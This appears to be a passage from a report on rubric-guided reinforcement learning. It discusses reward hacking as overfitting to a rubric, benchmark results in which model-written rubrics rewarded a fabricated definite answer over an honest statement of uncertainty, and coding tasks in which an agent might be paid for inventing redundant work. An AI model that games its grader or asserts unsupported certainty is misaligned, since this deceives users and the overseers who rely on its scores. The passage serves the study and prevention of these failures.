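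Revising the rubric during training could catch tricks that the agent learns later. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, compare reward hacking to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of one rubric. They warn that updating the rubric and the agent together can create feedback loops and let the criteria drift. A developer who revises the rubric during training also needs a separate, fixed rubric to measure progress.

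*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests rubrics but does not offer a defence. It gave eleven models questions that the supplied evidence could not answer, and had each model write a grading rubric. One question demanded a definite probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, though the evidence included no prevention trials. One model's rubric gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, as if the lack of trials proved that the drug had no effect. An answer asserting 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no probability scored 36.

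Across 150 such questions, an unsupported answer scored at least as high as the honest one in 8–26% of cases, depending on which model wrote the rubric. On 45 questions chosen for their difficulty, the lowest rate for any model's rubrics was 36%, while the rate was zero for reference rubrics that correctly stated what the evidence supported. The rates also depend heavily on the checker, and changing only the checker moved the rate for one model's rubrics on those 45 questions from 33% to 76%. The benchmark is therefore better for finding individual faults, or for comparing rubrics under one fixed checker, than for estimating how common the faults are.

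Coding tasks can have the same problem as these questions, which are not about code. In sudo L7, the user of a charitable-giving app asked for a feature that already existed, and a rubric written from the request alone might have rewarded the agent for building it again. A developer can add some tasks like this to the training set, along with bug reports that nobody can reproduce, and check that the rubric scores explaining the problem higher than inventing a patch.
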